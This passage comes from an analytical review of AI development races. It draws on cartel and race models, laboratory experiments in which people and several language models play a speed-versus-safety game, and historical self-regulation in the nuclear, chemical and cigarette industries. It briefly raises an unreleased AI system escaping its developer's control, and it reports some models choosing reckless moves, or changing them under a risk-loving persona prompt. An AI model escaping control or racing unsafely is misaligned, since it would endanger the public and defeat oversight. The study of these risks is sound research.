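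For example, with a lag of 0.8, a firm that cheats can get 0.4 ahead, and cheating is worth 0.406, so pacing fails. If inspectors cut the lag to 0.4, the firm gets only 0.2 ahead and cheating is worth 0.389, so pacing can last. Inspectors have to be faster when the risk is lower. The longest tolerable lag is 0.27 at a hazard rate of 0.75 and only 0.09 at 0.6. At a hazard rate of 1 or more, firms can pace however long the lag is.

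In cartel theory, no amount of patience can sustain an agreement if cheating wins the whole market permanently. In the AI races modeled here, a developer that cheats can gain a permanent lead and still be worse off than if it had cooperated, because its rival keeps part of the market and the danger it has created puts its own profits at risk.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance through embedded evaluators such as the research nonprofit METR. An evaluator shortens the lag in the model only if it tells the rival what it finds. A report that only the inspected company sees might improve that company's safety work, but it wouldn't deter a sprint.

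Faster inspection also doesn't end a race by itself. When two firms start level and each expects the other to race, racing is a best response at every lag, even when the hazard rate is above the upper cutoff. Above that cutoff, racing fails as an equilibrium only under a stricter test, which requires the strategy to make sense in every situation, including when one firm is ahead. Inspectors can therefore protect an understanding between level firms only after the firms have reached one.

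The model probably understates the rewards of secrecy. A developer can use an unreleased AI system to help build the next one, so a hidden lead could grow instead of staying at L(1 − g). An unreleased system can also be dangerous, for example if it escapes its developer's control, but in the model, risk begins only at release.

### If stopping is permanent

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, studied a harder decision. Both firms advance at full speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can't start again because it has lost the teams and equipment it would need. Only further development is dangerous, so once both firms have stopped, the risk disappears and they go on earning from what they have built. If only one stops, the danger continues and its rival takes more and more of its business.

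When the firms can immediately see each other stop, the race always ends between two limits. The lower limit is where a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. The upper limit is where a firm level with its rival would stop if it wrongly assumed its rival would advance no further. In both cases, the firm keeps going as long as a little more progress raises its profits by a larger percentage than it adds to the chance of disaster.

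At the upper limit, each firm knows that if it stops, the other will see this and want to stop too. Either firm can therefore end the race on its own, and neither has a reason to continue. In this setting, stopping first is safe as long as the other firm is watching and behaves rationally.

In one of the paper's examples, the value of a firm's product grows at rate 0.3 with its own progress, and a firm that is one unit ahead gets 73% of the market. The hazard rate starts at 0.2 and grows at rate 0.4. For a firm level with its rival, more progress is worth 0.3 from the better product and 0.5 from the larger market share, so it keeps going until the hazard rate reaches 0.8. This gives an upper limit of about 3.5 units on how far level rivals might go, while the lower limit is about 1.9. If market shares didn't depend on progress, both firms would stop at about 1.0.

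A limit on the race doesn't make it safe. Adding up the hazard along the way gives a 22% chance of disaster before the firms stop if market shares are fixed. With competition for customers, the chance is 44% if they stop at the lower limit and 78% if they stop at the upper one. Level firms also tend to stop late in this example. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh calculated, both continue to the upper limit. This fits the theories in which equals race hardest, although here they eventually stop.

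The result depends on the danger ending when development does. In the July draft of the paper, Fudenberg and Koh also considered risk that persists after everyone has stopped. Stopping then no longer removes the existing risk, so a firm compares its gain from more progress with how fast the risk is growing. In the example, the risk never grows fast enough to justify giving up a gain of 0.8, so the upper limit disappears. Firms already facing severe danger have less future profit to protect, and a uniformly higher risk can prolong the race.

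### Trust and the speed of detection

If firms learn only after a delay that a rival has stopped, the firm that stops first takes a risk. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a constant hazard rate of 1, a discount rate of 0.1, and profits that rise at rate 0.5 with a firm's own progress and fall at rate 0.25 with its rival's. Each firm gets 10 if they stop together and 1.18 if they race forever. A firm that stops while its rival never does gets 0.74.

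In this example, racing forever is an equilibrium if firms take longer than 15 units of time, on average, to find out that a rival has stopped. If the average delay is shorter, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping, because the small chance that the rival finds out and stops before a disaster makes stopping worthwhile. But each firm would still rather stop second, so both may keep racing for a while. Faster detection shortens this period because the second firm has less time to profit after its rival stops.

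The greater problem is doubt about whether the rival would ever stop. Suppose each firm thinks there is some chance that the other is rational, and that otherwise it will race on whatever happens. The July draft calls this chance trust. There are up to three zones:

- **Low trust:** both firms race forever in every equilibrium, and disaster is certain.
- **Medium trust:** rational firms may stop together at once, but racing forever is also an equilibrium.
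- **High trust:** stopping together is still possible, and rational firms can no longer be certain to race forever.

The boundaries depend on how quickly firms detect a stop. In the example, they are:

| Average delay in detecting a stop | Racing is the only outcome if trust is below | Certain racing is ruled out if trust is above |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 7.3% | 25.9% |
| 1 | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 0.5 | 7.9% | 7.9% |

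At the two shorter delays, there is no medium zone. As detection gets faster, the first boundary rises and then falls. If trust is 8.3%, for example, the firms can stop together when the average delay is 3.3, can't stop at all when it is 1, and can stop together when it is 0.5.

The race can end in two ways. If the firms plan to stop at the same time, each is tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that the other really stopped. Waiting for confirmation is dangerous when detection is slow, but faster detection makes it safer, so the plan fails. If one firm is to stop first and the other to follow, faster detection helps, because the first firm spends less time stopped while the other is still racing. Better monitoring can therefore make a joint stop unworkable before it becomes good enough for the firms to stop one after the other.

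In the example, faster detection does harm only when rivals have little trust in each other, between about 7% and 12%. Above that range, firms can stop together at any speed of detection, and faster detection only makes racing less likely. Raising the discount rate from 0.1 to 0.5 shrinks the prize for stopping and moves the harmful range to between 22% and 36%.

Even with instant detection, firms need some trust to stop racing. At a discount rate of 0.1, they race forever if trust is below about 5%. More trust can make up for some delay in detection. If the average delay is 0.5 and each firm thinks there is a 50% chance that the other is rational, the chance that two rational firms race forever is below 1% in every equilibrium.

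### Does transparency make a race safer?

These results seem to conflict with the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues, in which knowing a rival's capabilities can make a single race more dangerous.

The models disagree because they let firms use information about a rival's capability differently. In a single race, a developer that learns it is level with its rival can only adjust its own precautions, once. It can't use the information to enforce a promise, because neither firm can respond to what the other does. When the race continues over time, a rival's capability also shows how fast it has been developing, so a developer can detect and punish a rival that secretly speeds up.

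Inspection can help developers sustain an understanding to hold back if they have one, but otherwise they may learn from it only how close the race is. Developers whose released models are nearly tied already know the race is close, so they have less to lose from inspection revealing this and more to gain from learning what their rivals have not released.

Once the firms are level and have agreed on a speed, each needs to know only whether the other is keeping to it, and an inspector could report this without publishing exact capabilities. Before that, a leader deciding whether to wait for a laggard would need to know how far behind it is.

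Neither *Racing to Ruin* nor *Cooperating against Catastrophe* combines reversible restraint with doubts about the rival, which is probably closest to the situation of AI developers. In *Racing to Ruin*, faster detection can do harm because stopping is permanent and the rival may be unwilling ever to stop. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can slow down a little and speed up again, but neither doubts that the other is rational. Being able to resume should make it less risky to hold back first, since a firm whose rival doesn't follow can start racing again, having lost only some ground.

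### How far the results carry over

Both models have only two firms. The argument for the upper limit in *Racing to Ruin* extends to more firms, because each firm that stops knows the others are watching, and the last one left also prefers to stop. It doesn't cover an outsider that nobody can observe or that doesn't fear the disaster. In the model of pacing, an outsider 0.2 behind two firms advancing at speed 0.5 would catch up in 0.4 units of time if it raced. After that, the two firms' restraint would no longer keep the frontier at the safety threshold.

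Most of the analysis also assumes that the firms have identical profit functions. But even when their profits differ, level firms can hold back together only if each prefers that to both racing, so the less willing firm determines whether they can. Two developers with equally capable models might be unable to hold back together if one depends much more on rapid growth.

A similar problem arises if the firms disagree about the danger. This cannot happen in the models, where everyone knows the hazard rate. In the worked example, a firm that believes the hazard rate is 0.4 would rather race than pace, even if its rival correctly believes the rate is 0.9. Evidence that brings the firms' estimates together could therefore matter as much as faster inspection. Fudenberg and Koh may be too pessimistic in another respect, since the firms they model care only about lost profits. Firms that also cared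 about the harm to everyone else would pace at lower levels of risk.

Perhaps the most important assumption is that the race has no finish line. In the patent race that Fudenberg and colleagues studied in 1983, a truce between equals could fail because a single secret step was enough to win. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that falls behind still has customers and can still race to hurt a rival that cheated, so its threat to do so helps deter cheating. If developers believe that a lead of a few months would let one of them take everything, that threat no longer deters them, and a truce between level rivals could fail as it could in the patent race.

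## Experiments with people and language models

The theories so far assume that firms work out their best strategy and expect their rivals to do the same. Experiments can test whether people behave this way. Experimenters can also vary how equal the rivals are while keeping the rest of the market the same, which isn't possible when studying historical cartels.

### Equal and unequal firms

In *Mergers, Asymmetries and Collusion*, Fonseca and Normann (2008) ran 24 markets with 60 participants at the University of London. Each participant set one firm's price for at least 30 rounds, without talking to the others. In every market, 300 simulated customers were each willing to pay up to 100 for one unit, and they bought from the cheapest firm first. Together, the firms could serve 402 customers. The experimenters varied only the number of firms and each firm's share of this capacity.

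| Capacity of each firm | Expected price if firms ignore the future | Average price charged |
|---|---|---|
| 134, 134 and 134 | 32 | 65 |
| 160, 134 and 108 | 48 | 44 |
| 201 and 201 | 66 | 78 |
| 268 and 134 | 83 | 73 |

Equal firms charged more than would be expected if they ignored the future, and unequal firms charged less. Across all the markets, inequality lowered the price by about 12, while having two firms instead of three raised it by about 20. Parity therefore helped firms keep prices up, but less than having fewer rivals did. In two-firm markets, the price difference between equal and unequal firms was only 5 and statistically weak.

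High prices don't prove that the firms had reached an understanding. In the equal markets, all the firms charged the same price in only 12 of 480 cases, and never twice in a row. Fonseca and Normann therefore warn against reading the results as stable collusion.

The experiment also contradicts part of the theory behind it. A large firm still earns a good profit in a price war when capacity is scarce, so in this market three equal firms need a discount factor of only 0.33 to collude, while two need 0.50. Three firms should therefore have found it easier to collude than two, but they charged less. Collusion was also possible in theory in all four kinds of market, since the highest discount factor required was 0.67 and the chance of another round never fell below 0.83. Inequality still lowered prices, which suggests that an understanding gets gradually harder to reach as firms become less equal,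 even where theory allows it.

An older experiment had a similar result. Mason, Phillips and Nowell (1992), in *Duopoly Behavior in Asymmetric Markets*, had pairs of participants choose how much to produce for at least 35 rounds. In 19 pairs both participants had low costs, in 21 both had high costs, and in 25 one had low costs and the other high. The unequal pairs cooperated less and took longer to settle on stable production levels.

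*An Experimental Analysis of the Complications in Colluding when Firms are Asymmetric* (Mason, 2018) later used the same data to estimate where output settled. Two low-cost firms would each produce 32 units if they competed and 24 if they maximized their joint profit. They settled at about 29 each, roughly a third of the way from competition to full cooperation. In the unequal pairs, the low-cost firm would produce 36 units under competition and the high-cost firm 24, and they settled at about 33 and 24.5. Total output was therefore 9% below the competitive level in equal pairs and 4% below it in unequal pairs.

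In the unequal pairs, only the low-cost firm held back its output. In the cartel examples with unequal costs, by contrast, the low-cost firm was the harder one to keep in an agreement. Mason suggests that players may dislike earning less than their rivals, or that small firms may be less patient. If lagging AI developers feel the same way, they might reject a pause that preserves the leader's advantage even if it would benefit them too. But the estimates for unequal pairs are imprecise. The standard error for the high-cost firm's output is more than 4 units, so that firm could also have cut its output somewhat.

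### What happens when firms can talk

Harrington, Hernan Gonzalez and Kujal (2016), in *The Relative Efficacy of Price Announcements and Express Communication for Collusion*, compared markets where sellers could announce prices without committing to them with markets where they could also chat freely by typing. In the unequal pairs, one firm could make 18 units cheaply and the other only 6. The experimenters chose costs that kept the competitive price at about 54 in every market, so this inequality could matter only if the firms tried to collude. The best price for colluding firms was 102.

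Announcements led to coordinated high prices only when there were two equal sellers. Two unequal sellers also raised their prices after announcements, but the prices were unstable and showed little sign of coordination. Free chat led to coordinated high prices in every kind of market, and its advantage over announcements was largest when sellers were unequal or there were more than two.

This supports the idea from cartel research that parity matters most to firms that can't negotiate. Public calls for restraint by the heads of AI companies resemble the announcements, although they are usually much vaguer than a price. If the comparison holds, such calls would work best between two evenly matched developers, and adding a third might make them ineffective. Detailed talks could make up for a mismatch between developers or the presence of a third.

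In *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*, Fonseca and Normann (2012) studied how much firms gain from talking in markets of different sizes. They put 168 students in markets of two, four, six or eight equal firms, where the firm with the lowest price could serve every customer. In some rounds, the firms could chat for a minute before setting prices. Talking raised profits in markets of every size, though larger groups still found collusion harder. The gain was greatest in medium-sized markets, because pairs could already do fairly well without talking.

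The simple theory does not easily explain the results for eight firms. Eight equal firms need a discount factor of at least 0.875 to sustain an agreement, and in the later rounds the chance of another round was only 0.83. Strictly rational players would have expected any agreement to collapse, but chat still increased the firms' profits. People may keep promises for reasons other than fear of retaliation.

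In a separate set of four-firm markets, the firms could talk only in the first half of the session, but they kept colluding after the chat ended. Similarly, a short period of negotiation between AI developers could have effects that outlast the talks, provided the developers reach an understanding before the talks end.

Andres, an economist at the University of Potsdam, used machine learning to analyze the messages in a cartel experiment. The messages raised prices only when they were very explicit about how the cartel planned to behave, and they had no effect if a firm expressly distanced itself from the conversation. A shared statement that AI should be safe is much less explicit than a rule about how long to test a model.

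Parity may also reduce the need for a formal agreement. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018), in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, point out that firms that can already keep prices high tacitly have less reason to form a cartel. Evenly matched AI developers might likewise hold back without signing anything, so a count of signed agreements could understate parity's effect on coordination.

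### Races between level rivals

The market experiments test whether evenly matched competitors can cooperate. The evidence is mixed on the separate question of whether, when they don't cooperate, they race harder than unevenly matched competitors.

*The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (Aghion, Bechtold, Cassar and Herz, 2018) tested the neck-and-neck theory in a laboratory game. Participants paid for a chance to advance one step in technology. The experimenters varied how much two firms with equal technology could earn, with low earnings representing fierce competition. Fiercer competition led equal firms to invest more and laggards to invest less, especially when the game was short. It also left fewer pairs with equal technology.

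All of this matches the theory, but the experiment varied how fiercely level firms competed, not whether they were level. Zizzo's 2002 patent-race experiment tested the effect of the gap more directly and mostly did not find one, and Fallucchi and colleagues found that contestants tried hardest when their abilities were unequal. Laboratory evidence therefore supports the claim that level rivals invest to escape fierce competition better than it supports the general claim that rivals try harder in a closer race.

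### An AI race with online participants

Unlike those races, the one in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) included a choice between speed and safety. The researchers recruited people online and paired them as rival companies developing a technology. The main analysis includes 338 of these players. Every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5. Players could see their rival's past choices and progress. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

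The player with the most steps won 100 units of experimental currency, worth £2, or half of that in a tie. In each round, players also earned 1 unit each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. A winner or tied winner could lose all their earnings from the race in a setback. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

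These are the expected earnings in a race of nine rounds, the average length:

| Maximum risk | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each player, if both always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Each player, if both always choose Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| A player who chooses Unsafe once against a rival who never does | 109 | 103 | 99 |

A single Unsafe move is enough to break a tie and win the whole prize, so equal players face the strong temptation to race that race theories describe. At the two higher risk levels, players end up much worse off if both race than if both stay safe. At 10% risk, they do slightly better if both race, so there is no dilemma.

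Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses before collecting the data, and the results supported none of them. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups. They also expected a player's general attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe play, but it did not.

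The researchers added the 10% group later, and its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time. This group differed significantly from the others in a simple comparison, but not in a regression that controlled for nationality, age, sex and risk attitude. More than two thirds of the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with less than a quarter of the 60% group.

After these failures, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. The clearest was that players copied their rivals. In their fullest regression, a rival's Unsafe move in the previous round predicted an Unsafe move by the player (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). For a player who had just chosen Safe, this raises an even chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%.

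Such copying is to be expected in a trust game or a repeated prisoner's dilemma. It can sustain restraint as well as recklessness, since players were also more likely to choose Safe after a Safe move. But the evidence for copying is weaker in the preregistered type of analysis, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others. There, the coefficient fell to 0.282 (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may come from pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks.

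The evidence that falling behind causes recklessness is weaker, despite the paper's title. After a round in which both players chose Safe, being further ahead predicted less Unsafe play (coefficient −0.296 per step, p = 0.048). When the regression left out the player's first choice in the race, the effect was no longer significant (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again. Choosing Unsafe is also how a player gets ahead, which makes cause and effect hard to separate.

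The experiment cannot show the effect of parity. Every pair started level, and any later gap came from the players' own choices, so parity was never assigned at random. The regressions also treat position as a linear scale from behind to ahead, so they can detect whether laggards take more risks than leaders, but not whether rivals take the most risks when exactly tied. A better test would start some pairs level and others one or two steps apart.

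Another limitation is that the setback harms only the player who suffers it, whereas in most models of AI races a disaster harms everyone. The loser faces no setback, however many risks they took. At the 90% level, this can give players a reason to lose on purpose. In a nine-round race against a rival who always chooses Unsafe, a player expects about 7 from doing the same, but can keep 16.6 for certain by choosing Safe once and losing.

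### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same two-player game to seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with each model playing against a copy of itself. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. The three Gemini models, all from the cheaper Flash range, chose Unsafe 73% to 83% of the time.

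Most of the models also behaved much more uniformly than people. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of moves and found eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 showed only two. Opus chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low (10%) and almost never when it was high (90%). This is sensible play between two copies of one model, since racing together yields a slightly higher payoff at 10% and a much lower one at 90%. But a copy is an unusually predictable rival, so these results provide little evidence about whether models from competing developers would trust each other.

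People's choices were also far from the theoretical prediction. Fernández Domingos and Han had simulated a population that gradually adopts successful strategies. According to Pham and colleagues, the simulation with its main settings predicts Unsafe play 99% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%, but people's behavior barely changed between 60% and 90%. The simulation comes close to the human results only if its members choose much more randomly.

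To study larger races, Pham and colleagues tested two OpenAI models in groups of three to five:

| Share of Unsafe moves | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Neither model became steadily more reckless as the group grew. But this doesn't refute the theories in which more rivals mean more danger, because each combination of model, group size and risk level had only ten races, and there was no matching two-player race. Adding a player also changed the earnings in each round and made the instructions longer, so the effect of group size alone is unknown.

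In these larger races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was first or tied for first. This fits the idea that laggards gamble, but the figures combine ties with clear leads, so they can't show how parity compares with being ahead. The pattern reversed when the instructions described the company's executive as fond of risk. Changing that description moved some models from almost always choosing Safe to almost always choosing Unsafe, a far larger effect than position had.

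It is also unclear how well language models follow the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. More capable models may do much better, but whether they understand the consequences of their moves can't be judged from the moves alone.

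### Small stakes and real firms

The human participants played for small sums. The prize in the online AI race was worth £2, and Fonseca and Normann's two market experiments in London and Exeter paid about £16 and £14 on average for an hour's work. The head of an AI company has far more to lose, has advisers and months to think, and must answer to investors. Larger stakes could make firms more careful than students, or make them much more tempted to break an agreement. Harrington and colleagues call generalizing from such experiments to real markets "a precarious leap".

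Still, small stakes matter less for comparisons within an experiment. If equal and unequal pairs play for similar sums under the same rules, a difference between them is evidence that equality affects how people cooperate. It is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size. For instance, the average price difference of 12 in the London markets can't be converted into weeks of delay that AI developers would accept.

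Evidence from outside the laboratory makes the market results more credible. Davies, Olczak and Coles (2011), in *Tacit collusion, firm asymmetries and numbers*, note that recent experiments agree with the European Commission's merger decisions, in which the Commission mostly feared tacit collusion between two fairly equal firms. But economic theory may have shaped those fears.

The experiments on races offer much less support. They suggest that people respond to what their rivals do, but don't show whether a tie makes people more reckless than a small lead does. They also omit the most important feature of AI race models, a disaster that harms every competitor. An experimenter could easily add such a disaster by making a single setback wipe out both players' earnings. The experiment could then compare pairs who start level with pairs who don't, and let half the pairs in each group talk before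 playing.

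## Self-regulation in other industries and limits on arms

Historical cases include rivalries in which companies had billions of dollars at stake or governments feared for their survival. Laboratory experiments cannot reproduce those stakes, but the historical cases lack a control group. The table compares four attempts at mutual restraint among companies and two among governments.

| Case | Were the parties equal? | Did they compete directly? | What did they give up? | Who checked, and what happened to cheats? | Did it work? |
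|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants, from 1979 | No, but they used similar technology | Rarely | Privacy about their failings, and money | Peers, an insurer and a regulator; managers could lose their jobs | Probably |
| US chemicals, from 1989 | No | Often | Little that anyone measured | At first, each company itself; no expulsions | Not for pollution |
| US cigarettes, 1971 | No | Yes | Television and radio advertising | Anyone could see a breach; federal law | For the companies, probably |
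| CFCs, 1987 | No | Yes | A profitable product | Governments and atmospheric scientists; trade bans on countries outside | Yes |
| Battleships, 1922 | Only the top two | Yes | Ships built and planned | Rival navies; no set penalty | For about 14 years |
| Nuclear missiles, 1972 | Roughly | Yes | More launchers and missile defenses | Satellites; the other side could resume building | In part |

### A shared reputation after Three Mile Island

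In March 1979, a reactor core partly melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. That December, the American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that inspects every commercial nuclear plant in the country. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) tells the history of INPO, which Rees considers a surprising success. The title refers to the risk that another accident at any plant could turn the public against all the utilities. The Price-Anderson Act, a federal law, also requires every reactor owner to contribute if an accident at any plant costs more than that plant's insurance covers. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, calls this arrangement a "suicide pact".

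A shared reputation doesn't by itself make companies careful. Suppose an accident at any of 26 utilities costs each of them 100, and one utility can cut its own risk of an accident by one percentage point by spending 5 a year. The spending saves that utility an expected 1 and the whole industry 26, so the other utilities want it to spend the money, but it would rather not. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, describes this as the basic difficulty of self-regulation, since one company's failure often harms the whole industry. The utilities therefore needed a way to make each other spend the money.

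*Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the 2011 report by the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes how INPO does this. Every two years, about 20 people spend two weeks inspecting each plant and grade it from 1 (best) to 5. A third of them are permanent staff, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that one inspection. Once a year, INPO's president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and reveals every plant's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain why at the meeting.

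Besides avoiding embarrassment, utilities have a financial reason to seek good grades, because their mutual insurance company sees the grades and charges the best plants less. The insurer would also consider dropping any company that left INPO, and none had left by 2011. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but it tells the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, about serious problems at a particular plant.

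The case of Peach Bottom, a plant that Philadelphia Electric ran and partly owned, shows how much self-regulation depends on the regulator. In a letter to the regulator, Austin (1988), one of the utility's top executives, enclosed a long account by INPO's president, Zack Pate. INPO warned the utility about declining performance in December 1984 and gave the plant its lowest grade a year later. It kept warning the chief executive in letters and private meetings, but the problems continued until March 1987, when the regulator ordered the plant to shut down because operators were sleeping on shift. The utility later learned from interviews that everyone in the control room had been asleep on one occasion, and that operators had fought with rubber bands and paper balls on others.

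The oil spill commission says INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown. Pate's letter gives a less flattering account, in which General Electric engineers, hired to improve the operators' conduct, went to the regulator after managers failed to act. INPO's power was clearer after the shutdown. It attacked the utility's recovery plan, took its case to the board of directors, and asked the utility to show the letter to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the regulator. Several top executives lost their jobs. So INPO's well-informed private criticism, which had achieved little in more than two years, became effective once the plant was shut and outsiders were reading it.

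During INPO's first three decades, automatic emergency shutdowns became much rarer and the collective radiation accident rate fell to a sixth of its 1980s level, according to *Changing Business as Usual*. It is hard to tell how much of this improvement INPO caused, because every utility joined, leaving no comparison group. New equipment, stricter regulation and experience would also have helped.

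Some utilities owned one plant and others many, and they ran them with very different skill, so equality doesn't explain INPO's success. *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis, 2015), a talk by a former head of INPO, stresses a single crisis that shook the whole industry, nearly identical technology, the absence of trade secrets, and separate service regions, which meant utilities competed less. Ellis also mentions a strong leader, Bill Lee of Duke Power, and an ultimatum that made membership mandatory.

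The lack of competition among nuclear operators may matter less than it seems. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2011) studied the sale of about half of American reactors, over roughly the previous 15 years, to companies that sell power on the open market. Some policy makers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to raise profits, but Hausman (2014) reported that safety had not got worse. Still, an AI developer that takes more care may lose customers to a rival with a better model, while a careful power company doesn't risk losing its market to a better kind of electricity.

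Competition also changes how an accident at one company affects the others. After Three Mile Island, households could not switch utilities, so the other utilities shared the damage and gained no customers. An accident at one AI developer, like those of 2026, might bring stricter rules for all developers or send customers to its rivals. Only the prospect of stricter rules gives rivals a reason to police each other.

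The oil industry is closer to AI in this respect. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, the commission urged oil companies to copy INPO but expected this to be harder for them because they were more varied, used more secret technology and worried about antitrust claims. Their existing standards came from the American Petroleum Institute, which also lobbied for the industry. One industry representative told the commission that these standards increasingly expressed the "lowest common denominator". When unequal companies must all consent to a rule, one would expect it to be one that every member can easily meet.

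Still, in the commission's most telling comparison, the death rate per hour worked offshore from 2004 to 2009 was more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies worked in both. The commission attributed the difference to safety culture and regulation. Inequality among the companies doesn't seem to explain it, because they were no more equal in the North Sea than in the Gulf of Mexico.

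### Chemicals: a shared reputation without penalties

In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Polls showed that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989, the industry's American trade association adopted Responsible Care, a set of more than 100 management practices that all its members had to accept.

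Unlike INPO, the program had no inspectors. Companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress. The pollution code called for ongoing reductions but didn't specify their size. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members, but had expelled no one over the program by the time of King and Lenox's study, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

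King and Lenox used the emissions data that American factories must report by law, covering 246 toxic chemicals at 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They gave more weight to the more poisonous chemicals. They estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, then tested whether members improved on that norm faster than non-members.

Members of Responsible Care did not improve faster than other chemical companies. They improved more slowly in one set of regressions, and the difference was not statistically significant in another, which relies on companies that joined or left during the period. The industry cut its toxic emissions by nearly half and improved faster after 1990 than before, but the acceleration came from companies outside the program. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn critics' attention to non-members.

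Members were unequal, and their differences from other companies help explain the result. They were larger and better known, but also polluted more than others in the same line of business. A company as large as DuPont could gain from a better public image for the industry even if others did nothing, as Mancur Olson argued of groups with one large member. A dirty company could gain by hiding among cleaner ones, and the association couldn't stop it without penalties or outside checks.

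This mixture also makes the program's effect hard to measure, because companies that join may differ from the rest in ways the data don't record. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this by predicting membership from circumstances that shouldn't affect the plant in question, such as the characteristics of the company's other plants. Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the program, equal to about four years of the industry's average progress in reducing pollution. The size of the effect is uncertain, since an earlier draft of the paper, with fewer plants, found no average difference in pollution per unit of size, but neither version found that the program reduced pollution on average.

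The results for accidents are more favorable. Estimates for the same years suggest that membership prevented 0.7 to 3 accidents per 100 plants a year, depending on the method. One possible reason is that an explosion destroys a company's own plant and makes the news, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. If so, weak self-regulation works best where companies have their own reasons to be careful.

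From 2005 the association required outside certification, the remedy many critics had wanted. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents. Both studies could have missed a small effect. But the codes mostly governed procedures, so a company could perhaps satisfy an auditor without reducing its emissions.

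These findings matter for AI because developers have found embedded evaluators the easiest measure to accept. In the models of pacing, inspectors help because a rival learns of the breach and responds. Inspectors at Peach Bottom likewise changed little until others could act on what the inspectors knew. King similarly writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programs combine impartial checks with pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

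### Cigarettes: restraint that saved money

Safety cost the chemical companies money, whereas cigarette makers in the 1960s stood to save money by giving up some of their advertising. *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior In The Cigarette Industry* (1999) found that advertising had no significant effect on total demand for cigarettes but stimulated competition between the companies. If so, much of the advertising served to take customers from rivals or to keep them, as in the contests where evenly matched rivals spend the most and would gain the most from agreeing to spend less.

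No cigarette company could easily stop advertising alone. Americans were smoking less after the government's 1964 report on the dangers of smoking, and companies advertised harder to keep their market shares, according to an article from the Cato Institute. From 1968 to 1970, television and radio stations had to carry anti-smoking messages in reply to the advertisements, and smoking per person fell by 2.6% a year.

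In 1969 the cigarette companies offered to stop advertising on television and radio together if Congress would exempt the agreement from antitrust law. Congress instead banned the advertisements from January 2, 1971. The ban solved the usual problems of a cartel, because anyone with a television could detect a breach at once and the law applied to new companies as well as existing ones. The ban also ended the stations' duty to run free anti-smoking messages in response to cigarette advertisements, and smoking per adult rose slightly for the next few years.

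*Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban* (Eckard, 1991) compared several indicators of competition before and after the ban and concluded that the ban had reduced competition. Cigarette companies' profits also rose. Studies of tobacco share prices disagree about whether investors saw the ban as good news, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

The truce was another case of partial collusion, because it covered only broadcasting and the companies moved money into newspapers, magazines and billboards. According to Federal Trade Commission figures, total spending on advertising and promotion fell from about $361 million in 1970 to $252 million in 1971. By 1975 it had risen to $491 million, roughly the 1970 level after inflation.

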